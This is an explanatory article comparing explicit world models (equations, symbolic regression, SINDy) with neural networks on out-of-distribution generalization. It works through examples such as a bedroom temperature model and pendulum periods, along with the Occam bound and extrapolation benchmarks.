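# Do simple explicit world models generalize out of distribution better than neural ones?

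## What counts as a simple explicit world model, and what counts as out of distribution?

A world model is anything that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. For example, it might predict the chess position after a move, or the temperature of a room 15 minutes after the heater is set. The idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions on it before taking them, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues recount in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). Researchers in the 1960s wrote such models by hand, as rules for small, simple worlds. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gave the phrase its current association with neural networks. They trained a large neural network to predict how a game-like environment would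 respond, and then trained a small controller that used this network to choose actions.

A recent survey, also called *World Models* (2026), finds no universally accepted definition of "world model" and notes that people now apply the term to video generators that don't represent actions. The definition above excludes these generators.

An agent can plan by running its world model forward under several possible actions and picking the one with the best outcome. Often the runs that matter concern situations nobody has recorded. People have long had the intuition that a short equation will do better there than a trained network, because the equation states the law while the network only fits the data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues note in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) that some economists prefer structured models for roughly this reason. The question also matters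 for safety, since a person can read an equation before an agent acts on it. Whether the intuition is right depends a good deal on what "simple", "explicit" and "outside the data" mean.

### One room, two models

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, predicted the temperature of one bedroom in a Swiss apartment from more than three years of records. One of their models is the kind of rule a heating engineer would write for a thermostat. In essence:

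next temperature = T + a × (heating power) − b × (T − outdoor temperature) − c × (T − temperature next door) + s × (sunshine)

T is the temperature now, cooling counts as negative power, and a, b, c and s are numbers fitted to the records. The researchers' rules of thumb for this apartment were that full heating raises the temperature by 1 °C in two hours, and that being 25 °C warmer than outdoors lowers it by 1.5 °C in six hours. In 15 minutes, a room therefore gains 0.125 °C from full heating and loses about 0.06 °C to the outdoors at that difference. Leaving out the sun and the room next door, anyone can calculate by hand that a bedroom at 20 °C on a −5 °C day, with the heating full on, should reach about 20.06 °C after 15 minutes.

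The other model, an LSTM (a type of neural network for sequences), learned from the same apartment's records without an equation. It fitted its training data better than the equation did, but when the researchers gave it altered heating and cooling schedules, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. This is probably because people heat in winter and cool in summer, so the records contain almost no heating in July. Zou describes the general problem in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), distinguishing predictions of what is likely to happen from predictions of what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

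This example illustrates the intuition but is limited evidence for it. Nobody ran those altered schedules in the real bedroom, so we can tell that the sign was wrong but not how large each model's error was. On ordinary held-out data, the equation was mediocre. Its predictions three days ahead were off by 1.48 °C on average, compared with 0.88 °C for a third model that combined a similar equation with a neural network.

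### Explicit, simple, given, pure

An explicit world model consists of equations, rules or a program that a person can read and edit. A neural world model is stored in the learned weights of a neural network, where no single number stands for a property such as insulation. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction and describes the usual trade-off: executable simulators are transparent but take a lot of manual work, while networks are flexible but less consistent over many steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "explicit" differently, for any model that an agent can query directly to simulate the future, which includes many neural networks.

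An explicit model need not be simple. One common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down. The bedroom equation takes one line. The Integrated Forecasting System, the physics-based weather simulator of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had more than 2 million lines of code by about 2018, according to ECMWF's *How did the Integrated Forecasting System get its name?* Every line is explicit, but *Modernisation of the Integrated Forecasting System* (Sleigh, Bennet and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work on the system, calls it "less easy to understand" than it should be and larger than necessary, after decades of additions by hundreds of people. *Making sense of complexity* (Albughdadi, Sleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that ECMWF was piloting by August 2026 to help its staff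 navigate the code. The physical laws at the core of the system are short, but the forecast also depends on all the approximations added to them.

A model can be readable and perfectly accurate but useless for extrapolation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a lookup table that lists the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. If one row were deleted, the remaining rows would give no guidance about it. So if explicit models do extrapolate better, readability alone can't be the reason. They might do so because they are short, or because of the knowledge that people put into them.

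Another distinction, independent of the others, is whether people supply that knowledge or a machine learns it from data. Programmers can give a chess agent the rules of chess or let it learn them. Engineers call a model white-box if it is built entirely from physics and black-box if it is learned entirely from data. In a grey-box model, people write the form of the equation and fit its numbers to data, as with the bedroom. Machines can also learn explicit models. In *PoE-World* (2025), by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, a language model is given a short demonstration of an Atari game and writes small Python programs, totaling more than 4,000 lines, that together predict the objects in the next frame.

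Learned programs still contain human knowledge, though. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a learned program that detects when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. Roughly, it classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together, or else if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network, which seems a small loss for something so easy to read. But people had chosen "distance" and "acceleration" as building blocks of the programming language before the search for a program began.

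Finally, a model can be pure or hybrid, and pure models are rarer than the debate implies. Di Natale and colleagues' model adds the output of a neural network, which handles sunshine and the time of day, to that of a linear equation, which handles heating and heat loss. They prove that more heating always gives a warmer prediction, whatever the network has learned, as long as a few fitted constants stay in a sensible range. The guarantee does not cover sunshine. In weather forecasting, most AI models start from a description of today's atmosphere prepared by a physics-based system, so they too depend on explicit physics.

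### Four ways to leave the data behind

A case is out of distribution when it differs from the data used to build the model, whether in its range of values, its combination of elements, its mechanism or its whole environment. For robots, *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) counts changes in observations, task, dynamics or rewards. Statisticians use a coarser distinction that is useful here, between covariate shift and concept shift. Suppose x is the situation and action, and y is what happens next. The data then follow p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each situation and action occur together, and p(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given them. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, so the new cases still follow the old law. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) itself.

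The mildest departure from the training distribution is extrapolation in the strict sense, where test inputs fall outside the range of the training data. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict video of physical interactions, trains them on ropes 2.0 to 2.8 metres long and tests them on ropes of 3.1 metres.

A situation can be out of distribution because it combines familiar parts in a new way, even if each input stays within its old range. Piriyakulkij and colleagues altered the game Pong to have three balls and three opponents, each of a type already seen in the demonstration. Heating in July is another example, because the records contain both heating and July, but never together.

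A changed mechanism is a harder test. *DWM* (2026) trains a model on a pushing task at one setting of gravity and tests it at others. A model that keeps the old gravity will predict wrongly, however elegant its form. An equation with gravity as a named constant helps once a person or procedure corrects the constant. A network may adapt by other means. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a neural model that copes with altered mass, damping and friction, apparently by adjusting its running memory while its weights stay fixed.

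In a wholly new environment, such as an unfamiliar video game without instructions, an agent may have no relevant model to extrapolate from. A method for building models quickly can still carry over, so tests of this kind compare learning methods more than finished models.

A test that looks out of distribution may not be. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests that looked out of distribution. In some, they removed every material containing a given chemical element from the training data, then had the model predict the formation energies of those materials. Most of the tests were easy. On one large database, a graph neural network explained over 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests that left out an element, and a simple model built from decision trees did so in 68%. The test materials mostly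 lay in regions that the training data already covered well. On the hard cases, such as compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes hurt.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a test point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. With more than about 100 variables, almost no new point does. By that definition, nearly everything a modern network does is extrapolation, so the word doesn't help tell hard tests from easy ones. It seems better to specify which variables changed in each test, and how.

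Which kind of model generalizes better can depend on what counts as out of distribution. Andrews and colleagues predicted how people value gambles, using two standard economic formulas and two black-box methods (a random forest and kernel regression, neither of them a neural network). The black boxes did slightly better within most groups of subjects, but their accuracy varied widely when they were applied to new groups. A random forest's error ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times the best achievable, compared with 1.02 to 2.62 for one of the formulas, cumulative prospect theory. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers kept only the groups that had faced the same gambles, so the formulas' advantage came from the change in gambles, and the change in people mattered little.

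### What a fair comparison needs

Both sides should get the same data. The agent in *PoE-World* beat a neural one that had practised Pong for 100,000 steps and lost to the same one after 20 million, so the verdict depends on which budget the reader thinks reasonable. (The neural agent there had no world model either. It learned directly which button to press.)

Models being compared should also predict the same quantity. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much earlier work on extreme weather broke this rule. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the possible futures, which is less extreme than most of them. Evaluators had compared such averages with a single physics-based run, which is one possible future and can be extreme. When Wessel and colleagues compared the full range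 of forecasts from both kinds of model, the AI models did better on record-breaking heat.

Success on one target also doesn't guarantee success on another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well even in solar systems it had never seen. But when they briefly retrained it to output forces, it produced laws of gravity that did not resemble Newton's.

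Evaluators should define the test in advance. Wessel and colleagues defined a record as any value above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, and scored forecasts for every day of 2022. Scoring only the days with records would favour any model that tends to predict temperatures that are too high.

The remaining condition, equal prior knowledge, is the easiest to break. The bedroom equation includes the fact that heaters warm rooms before it is fitted to any data, while the LSTM had to learn this from records that barely show it. The equation's correct sign is therefore evidence that knowing physics helps, but it is little evidence about equations themselves. The hybrid makes this fairly clear, because building the same knowledge into a network's structure also gave its predictions the right sign. A cleaner experiment changes one thing at a time. *Towards Scalable Physically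 Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) tests the same network with the physics built in, with the physics as a penalty during training, and with no physics.

Often a model is given the right variables rather than an equation, and this help is harder to notice. *PoE-World* receives a list of objects with positions and speeds from a detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game, and the language model that writes its programs was very probably trained on text about Pong. Neural networks also benefit from being given the right variables. In the materials tests, models that described each element by properties such as electronegativity could relate an element absent from their training data to those in it, while a language model that treated elements only as words did worst in most of the tests that left an element out.

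An engineer choosing a model of a bedroom has no reason to ignore the physics people already know. Testing the equation without that knowledge matters for an agent in a place where nobody has written the law down, because the agent has to find the variables as well as the rules.

| Evidence | Explicit side | What people supplied beforehand | Rival | Main shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom temperature (Di Natale and colleagues) | One-line equation | The form of the equation | LSTM; hybrid | New combinations |
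| Valuing gambles (Andrews and colleagues) | Short economic formulas | The form of the formulas | Random forest; kernel regression | New gambles, new people |
| Record heat (Wessel and colleagues) | Simulator of over 2 million lines | Physics and decades of tuning | Neural weather models | Wider range |
| Planetary orbits (Vafa and colleagues) | Newton's laws, as the yardstick | The true law | Network trained on orbits | New solar systems, then a new target |
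| Atari games (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) | Learned program of over 4,000 lines | Objects, positions and speeds | Neural agent without a world model | New combinations |

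## Why would a short formula extrapolate better than a network?

People usually give two reasons. The first is that a short formula is unlikely to fit the data by luck. A theorem supports this, but only for new data from the same distribution as the old. The second is that a formula keeps the same form outside the range of the data, while a network's output there could be anything. But that form is reliable there only if the formula is right, and the shortest formula that fits the data isn't always the right one.

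### A pendulum timed at small swings

Suppose someone hangs a small weight from a light rod 1 metre long, releases it from various angles up to 20 degrees, and times each full swing, there and back. The simplest law that fits is that every swing takes 2.006 seconds. The true period rises to 2.02 seconds at 20 degrees, so the law is off by at most 0.8% within the tested range. But a swing from 90 degrees takes 2.37 seconds, so the law's prediction is 15% too low.

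Suppose a neural network has learned the same timings perfectly. The most common kind of network continues in roughly a straight line beyond its data, for reasons explained below. If it kept the slope it had at 20 degrees, it would predict 2.13 seconds for the 90-degree swing, which is about 10% too low. This is better than the simplest formula's prediction, but both are poor.

The law that works at every angle describes the motion, and the period follows from it:

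angular acceleration = −(g/ℓ) × sin θ

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, ℓ is the length of the rod and g is the strength of gravity. Friction aside, simulating this equation from any starting angle gives the right period. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, and replacing sin θ with θ gives the constant period. The correct law is therefore slightly longer than the wrong one, and timings of swings up to 20 degrees barely distinguish them.

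The table also includes a compromise, which multiplies the constant period by 1 + θ²/16 (θ in radians). It looks accurate until the swings get very wide.

| Model | 20° | 90° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant period | 2.01 s | 2.01 s | 2.01 s |
| Straight line from the edge of the data | 2.02 s | 2.13 s | 2.25 s |
| Constant period with one correction | 2.02 s | 2.32 s | 3.11 s |
| Equation of motion (correct) | 2.02 s | 2.37 s | 4.89 s |

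Having the right form matters most here. Preferring a short formula is useful if it leads to that form, but in this case it leads to a wrong one.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem is known as the Occam bound, after the old principle of preferring simpler explanations. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a general version. Before seeing any data, someone fixes a code that writes each hypothesis as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Let L be the number of bits for a hypothesis, n the number of examples, and δ the risk of bad luck that one is willing to accept. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the error must lie between 0 and 1, like the share of predictions that are wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

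true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof starts with one hypothesis chosen in advance, for which the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With many hypotheses to choose from, some will look good by luck, so the proof divides the accepted risk δ among them, giving each hypothesis of L bits a share of δ × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ because no code string is a prefix of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives the square root.

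With L = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06. For a hypothesis of a million bits, the term is 5.9, which makes the bound useless because no error exceeds 1. Lowering the term to 0.06 would take about 96 million examples.

We can apply this to the pendulum by counting a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than 1%. With accurate timings, the constant-period law makes no mistakes up to 20 degrees. If the law takes 100 bits to write and there are 10,000 timings, we can be 95% confident that at most 6% of further predictions will be wrong, provided the new swings come from the same mix of angles, and in fact none will be. At 90 degrees every prediction is wrong, which doesn't contradict the bound because the mix included no 90-degree swings.

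The bound also depends less on simplicity than its name suggests. At most 2^100 hypotheses can have codes of 100 bits or fewer, while 10,000 yes-or-no questions have 2^10,000 possible sets of answers, so a hypothesis from such a limited list is unlikely to match all the answers by accident. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the classical guarantees would still hold for a small list made up entirely of complicated models.

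The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of a formula's simplicity. The formula sin(αx) has only one parameter, but with a suitable α it can reproduce any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of well-chosen points. Counting bits captures this hidden complexity, because such an α takes a great many digits to write down.

### Simple in which language?

Predicting a pendulum's swings at 90 degrees from timings up to 20 degrees requires an assumption that the data can't supply. The pendulum might obey the equation of motion up to 20 degrees and take 5 seconds per swing beyond that. This hypothesis fits every timing as well as the equation alone does. A learner that prefers short hypotheses rejects it because it is longer, and nearly everyone else would reject it too. But this preference gives correct predictions only if the world's laws tend to be short in the language the learner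 uses.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the preference into a complete method of prediction. It takes every program that could have produced the observations so far and averages their predictions, weighting each program by 2^(−length). The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the observations. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

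In theory, if some program generates the observations, the method's total expected error over an unlimited future has a limit, which grows with the length of that program. Unlike the Occam bound, this result doesn't require independent draws from one source. But it doesn't determine when the errors will come, and one could easily come the first time somebody releases the pendulum from 90 degrees.

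A formula's length also depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. That is negligible for a huge dataset, but the translator may be longer than a one-line law. The equation of motion takes a few symbols in a language with sin built in, but it needs a routine for calculating sines in a language with only addition and multiplication. The constant period is equally short in both. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that whether a model counts as simple always depends on the encoding.

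Physicists' formulas probably look short partly because physicists developed their notation along with the laws. This gives some reason to expect short formulas to extrapolate well in mechanics, but less reason in fields without that history. Asking a coding agent to keep its world model short relies on the same assumption that shorter models extrapolate better.

### What networks do beyond their data

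A network also has a built-in assumption about what lies outside its data, which comes largely from the units it is made of. Most modern networks use ReLU units or similar ones. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative (off) and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive (on). Far enough out in any direction, every unit stays either on or off, so the network's output follows a straight line.

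Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of trained networks usually become nearly linear just past the edge of the data. They fitted straight lines to predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the slope settles to a constant for two-layer networks under idealised conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps).

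As a result, their ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only when the training data covered every direction. If one input was always negative, or never varied, the errors were much larger. Xu and colleagues compare this to an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The bedroom records have a similar gap because they include no heating in July, although the network there was a different type.

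Networks built from other units can extrapolate other functions. Networks of tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not the other functions. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one didn't, because each extra layer introduces higher powers.

The same principle helps with harder tasks. An algorithm can find the shortest distance from one junction on a road map to every other by repeatedly updating each junction's distance. For each neighbour, it adds the neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road, and it keeps the smallest sum. If engineers build the step of taking the minimum into a neural network, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. In tests on this and two other tasks, suitably built networks predicted well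 on graphs of sizes absent from their training data. So networks, like formulas, can extrapolate because someone gave them the right form.

Tanh and sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so the output of a network made of them approaches a constant as its input grows. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that such a network with one input approaches its constant exponentially fast, and offers this as part of the reason networks extrapolate worse than physical laws. A constant would be badly wrong for the period of a pendulum, which grows without limit as the starting angle nears 180 degrees.

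But how quickly the network approaches its limiting behavior depends on its weights. A unit that computes tanh(0.01x) is still nearly linear at x = 20, even if the training data stopped at x = 1. The theorem therefore describes behavior that may appear only far outside the training range, and it doesn't explain errors just beyond that range.

Dakhmouche and Gorji replaced a small sigmoid network with a sum of sub-networks of different depths. Outside the training range, this cut the mean squared error on a sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08, but it made the results on a tanh curve worse. On electricity data, the improvement was 23% for the shortest forecast window and about 1% for the longest, averaged over only three runs. The new network is also made of sigmoid units and must eventually level off too, so levelling off was probably not the main problem with the old one.

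### Having the right terms

Dakhmouche and Gorji also argue more generally that a model with too little variety in its building blocks can't extrapolate reliably. They prove a version in which all the building blocks satisfy one linear differential equation with constant coefficients. In that case, there is always a smooth function that fits the data as closely as one likes but is as far as one likes from everything the model can express.

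This condition describes lists of formula terms better than it describes networks. The terms 1, x, x² and x³ all have a fourth derivative of zero, so any weighted sum of them does too, whereas tanh units satisfy no equation of that kind. The argument therefore shows a weakness of formulas fitted from a list that lacks the right term, rather than the weakness of networks it was meant to show.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) show how much depends on that list in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. One of their test cases is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys. In one standard form, the force on the ball is x − x³ plus some friction, so it can come to rest at x = 1 or x = −1. The researchers gave each method recordings from one valley and tested its predictions for the other.

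The explicit model came from SINDy, a method that describes motion with as few terms as possible from a list people supply. When the list included the cubic term, SINDy recovered a law that held in both valleys. Without that term, the law was right only near the data, because close to x = 1 the force is nearly −2(x − 1), a formula that works locally but describes only one valley.

Göring and colleagues prove that, when the list contains the right terms, a single recorded path is normally enough to determine the law everywhere. The exception is a path whose points all satisfy an algebraic equation. For instance, if every data point lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, no method can tell x apart from x(x² + y²).

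Three kinds of network, each trained 50 times on the Duffing data, reproduced the valley they had data from but missed the other. More data from the same valley didn't help. According to the accompanying theorem, infinitely many systems agree perfectly in the observed valley but differ elsewhere, and a flexible enough network can represent any of them.

The networks had enough capacity for both valleys, since the same types of network learned both when they had data from both. But when networks that were already accurate in both valleys were retrained on only one, their error in the other rose about twentyfold.

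This is good theoretical support for formulas, but only when someone knows which terms to include. Göring and colleagues note that SINDy fails on many recordings of complex real systems, where nobody knows the right terms. Supplying an enormous list of terms doesn't solve this, because then many different laws fit the data again. Symbolic regression, which also searches for the form of the formula, has the same problem.

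Networks can get some of the same advantage from weaker assumptions. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, Trede, Doll and colleagues trained networks on families of simulated systems that differ in one setting, such as the strength of heating. They then had the networks predict behaviour at settings outside the training range, including beyond tipping points, where it changes qualitatively.

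Their method assumes that the control setting affects only a few of the interactions in the system, and affects them proportionally, as in many textbook equations. It doesn't require the equation itself. One test used the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. The training data came only from settings at which the system comes to rest. An ordinary network failed at the setting where the real system turns chaotic, but a network trained with a penalty that enforced the assumption stayed accurate far beyond that setting.

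In another test, Trede and colleagues let one learned quantity control where a system's resting point lies and another control how quickly the system moves towards or away from it. The network correctly predicted that a simulated chemical reaction would begin to oscillate at some settings and stop again at others, although it had seen neither change. These are all textbook systems that suit the assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that real systems may not. Still, the results count against the idea that only a written formula can predict such unseen changes.

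### Networks favour simplicity too

Wilson argues that the Occam bound depends on a trained network's size after compression, not on its number of weights. The bound would give no useful guarantee for a network with millions of arbitrary weights, but trained networks often compress very well, and larger ones can even compress to smaller files than small ones do. One network with millions of weights has a proven error of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

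Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured this preference in language models. They generated number sequences from arithmetic expressions of different lengths, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its expression, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did. Even GPT-2 models with random, untrained weights were far more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones.

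So the contrast between simple formulas and complicated networks is too crude. But the reply mostly concerns new data from the training distribution, and Goldblum and colleagues explicitly distinguish their subject from failures outside that distribution. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds that such guarantees are stronger when a learner's preferences match the data, so they too depend on what the world is like.

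Sterkenburg and colleagues object more strongly, arguing that calling such a property of a single model "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle, and that no theorem ties the property to good generalization. Their disagreement with Wilson is smaller than it sounds. The Occam bound is tighter for a model with a short code, but only because someone fixed the coding scheme before looking at the data.

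A network can also favour the wrong kind of simplicity. Göring and colleagues found that recurrent networks with ordinary random starting weights nearly always had a single resting point. This biases them toward the wrong answer for a system with two valleys, which has a resting point in each.

A learner that minimises total description length needs less data to abandon an overly simple hypothesis when the measurements are more precise. Total description length is the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits needed to record how the data depart from it. Suppose the pendulum's correction for wide swings takes 20 bits to write down. If the timer typically errs by a tenth of a second, the correction shortens the total description only after about 6,000 timings, spread evenly up to 20 degrees. If the timer errs by a millisecond, one timing is enough on average. Better measurements could therefore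 lead the learner to abandon the constant period even if no swing exceeds 20 degrees.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks switch hypotheses when this kind of calculation predicts they will. The networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the reliable cue. In some experiments, its colour also tended to match the answer, so colour was an easy shortcut that would fail once the colours changed. In others, the competing cue was a set of watermarks. These predicted the answer better than shape did, but the network had to memorise them, and they would also fail in a new setting.

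The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In the watermark experiments, they relied on shape at first but stopped once they had enough data to learn the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variants.

The preference for simplicity therefore protected the network when the reliable rule was also the easier one to learn, and hurt it in the other case. Digits with separable cues are very different from a world model, but this directly tests whether shorter hypotheses still hold after a distribution shift.

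Researchers can choose which kind of simplicity training favors. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks that started from a perfect solution moved away from it when trained with the usual penalties on large weights or with no penalty. A penalty on description length selected the perfect solutions over approximations. Formal languages suit this method unusually well because they have short, exact rules.

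## Do formulas found by symbolic regression hold outside the data?

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as its constants. If it finds the true form, the formula's predictions are usually nearly exact well outside the training range. But many wrong formulas also fit the data, and some of them do far worse than a neural network outside that range. How well symbolic regression generalizes therefore depends mostly on how often it finds the right formula, which varies a lot by problem.

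### How the search works

A computer stores each candidate formula as a tree. For example, 2.006 + 0.125 × θ × θ is roughly the pendulum law with one correction. Its tree has the plus sign at the top, the multiplication signs below it, and the numbers and variables at the ends of the branches.

The classic method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random trees and measures how well each one fits the data. Those that fit better are more likely to survive. The program makes new trees from the survivors by mutation, which changes part of a tree (for example, a plus sign into a multiplication sign), and by crossover, which swaps branches between two trees. It repeats this for many generations.

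For each form of the formula, most programs use a standard optimiser in a separate step to find the constants that minimise the error. Otherwise the search might reject the right form because its constants were bad.

Left alone, the trees keep growing, as Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, explain. PySR, a popular open-source program, therefore keeps the best formula of each length. This gives a curve of accuracy against length, and someone still has to choose a formula from it. One option is simply to take the most accurate. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, also used a PySR score that compares each formula with the next shorter one on the curve:

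score = ln(error of the shorter formula ÷ error of this one) ÷ (number of symbols added)

We can work this out for the pendulum. Suppose the swings are spread evenly up to 20 degrees, the timer is typically off by a millisecond, and formulas may use only addition and multiplication.

| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error (ms²) | Score | Prediction at 90° (true value 2.37 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
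| a | 1 | 22 | – | 2.01 s |
| a + b × θ | 5 | 2.3 | 0.56 | 2.07 s |
| a + b × θ × θ | 7 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 2.32 s |

The straight line gets the best score, although its prediction at 90 degrees is 13% too low and the longer formula's is only 2% too low. With a timer ten times as precise, the longer formula would get the best score. So which formula is chosen from the curve can affect extrapolation as much as the search does.

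### Other ways to find a formula

AI Feynman (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) trains a neural network on the data, then examines the network for symmetries or for variables whose effects can be separated. It uses these to split the problem into smaller ones. It can also use the variables' physical units.

In an equation-learner network, the trained network is itself the formula. Martius and Lampert replaced the usual units with operations such as sine, cosine and multiplication, and Sahoo and colleagues later added division. Removing unneeded connections can then leave an equation short enough to read. But in *UniSymNet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Martius and Lampert's design recovered none of the formulas in eight collections of small problems. They attribute this to its fixed architecture, which tends to produce long formulas that overfit.

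UniSymNet uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. After training on many generated examples, the transformer predicts the structure of a formula from new data, and an optimiser fits the numbers in it. Several other recent methods also use transformers trained this way.

### Doubling the range

In one of the more informative extrapolation tests, Morales and Sheppard generated 10,000 data points from each of 13 formulas with two to four variables. They compared six existing symbolic methods, their own method (SeTGAP) and ordinary ReLU networks tuned for each problem. The test points lay outside the training range in every variable, up to twice its limits. They repeated everything ten times with new data.

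One of the formulas was

y = sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) + e^(1.2x₃)

with x₃ between −3 and 3 in the training data. PySR recovered this form in eight of ten runs, and its mean squared error outside the range was 0.05, compared with 92,900 for the network. In the run that Morales and Sheppard print, another method, uDSR, found the sine correctly but replaced the exponential with a fourth-degree polynomial. At x₃ = 3 the polynomial gives about 35, close to the true 37. At x₃ = 6 it gives 343, and the true value is 1,339. Over all ten runs, uDSR's error was 57,300, which is not much better than the network's.

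The table gives the mean squared error outside the range for this and four other problems. The brackets show how many of the ten runs recovered the right form.

| True formula | Neural network | PySR | uDSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) + e^(1.2x₃) | 92,900 | 0.05 (8) | 57,300 (0) |
| sin(x₀e^(x₁)) | 2.4 | almost 0 (9) | 0 (10) |
| A polynomial in four variables | 2,869 | 221,000 (0) | almost 0 (9) |
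| log(2x₁ + 1) − log(4x₀² + 1) | 0.06 | 779 (1) | 10.6 (6) |
| 5.5 + (1 − x₀/4)² + √(x₁ + 10) × sin(x₂/5) | 31 | 99 (0) | 1,320 (0) |

Across all the problems, the six existing methods had a larger average error than the network in 34 of 76 comparisons. A few very bad runs inflated some of these averages. PySR's error of 779, for example, has a standard deviation about three times as large, which suggests that one run in ten produced nearly all of it. Even so, someone who runs the program only once can't tell whether that run was a bad one.

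Division is one cause of such failures. On the last problem in the table, the method TPSR found a formula containing 1/(x₀ + 14.596). This term is harmless in the training range, where x₀ is between −10 and 10. But at x₀ = −14.596 the denominator is zero, and near this point, called a pole, the prediction grows without limit. TPSR's average error on this problem was about 14 million. A ReLU network's predictions continue in straight lines far from the data, which may also be wrong, but they have no poles.

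Some wrong formulas extrapolate well. For the function x₀⁴/(x₀⁴ + 1) + x₁⁴/(x₁⁴ + 1), one method returned the constant 2. This misses the dip around zero, but the true value is within 0.004 of 2 everywhere in the extrapolation test.

A formula of the right form can also fail outside the data if its constants are slightly off. Another of the test functions contains 0.15e^(1.5x₀). At x₀ = 10, twice the training limit, changing 1.5 to 1.501 raises the prediction by about 4,900. When Morales and Sheppard added 1% noise to the data for this function, SeTGAP's error outside the training range rose from 0.3 to about 205.

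Without noise, SeTGAP recovered the form of all 13 formulas in every run and always extrapolated better than the neural networks, although it derives its formulas from those same networks. It varies one input to the network at a time, and a transformer recognises the shape of the response. The network has therefore learned enough within the range of the data for SeTGAP to recover the formula, even though the network's own predictions fail outside that range.

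However, the transformer has extra information from training on a large set of generated formulas. Morales and Sheppard also chose test problems that their method could express. The method failed on an eight-operator formula from another benchmark because its training formulas had at most seven operators.

### A good fit is weak evidence of the right formula

Li and colleagues also tested extrapolation on short formulas in one or two variables, using intervals twice as long as the training range. They compared two symbolic methods with an ordinary neural network and a support vector machine, another standard learning method. On x³ + x² + x, for instance, all four methods fitted the training data, but the symbolic ones did better beyond it.

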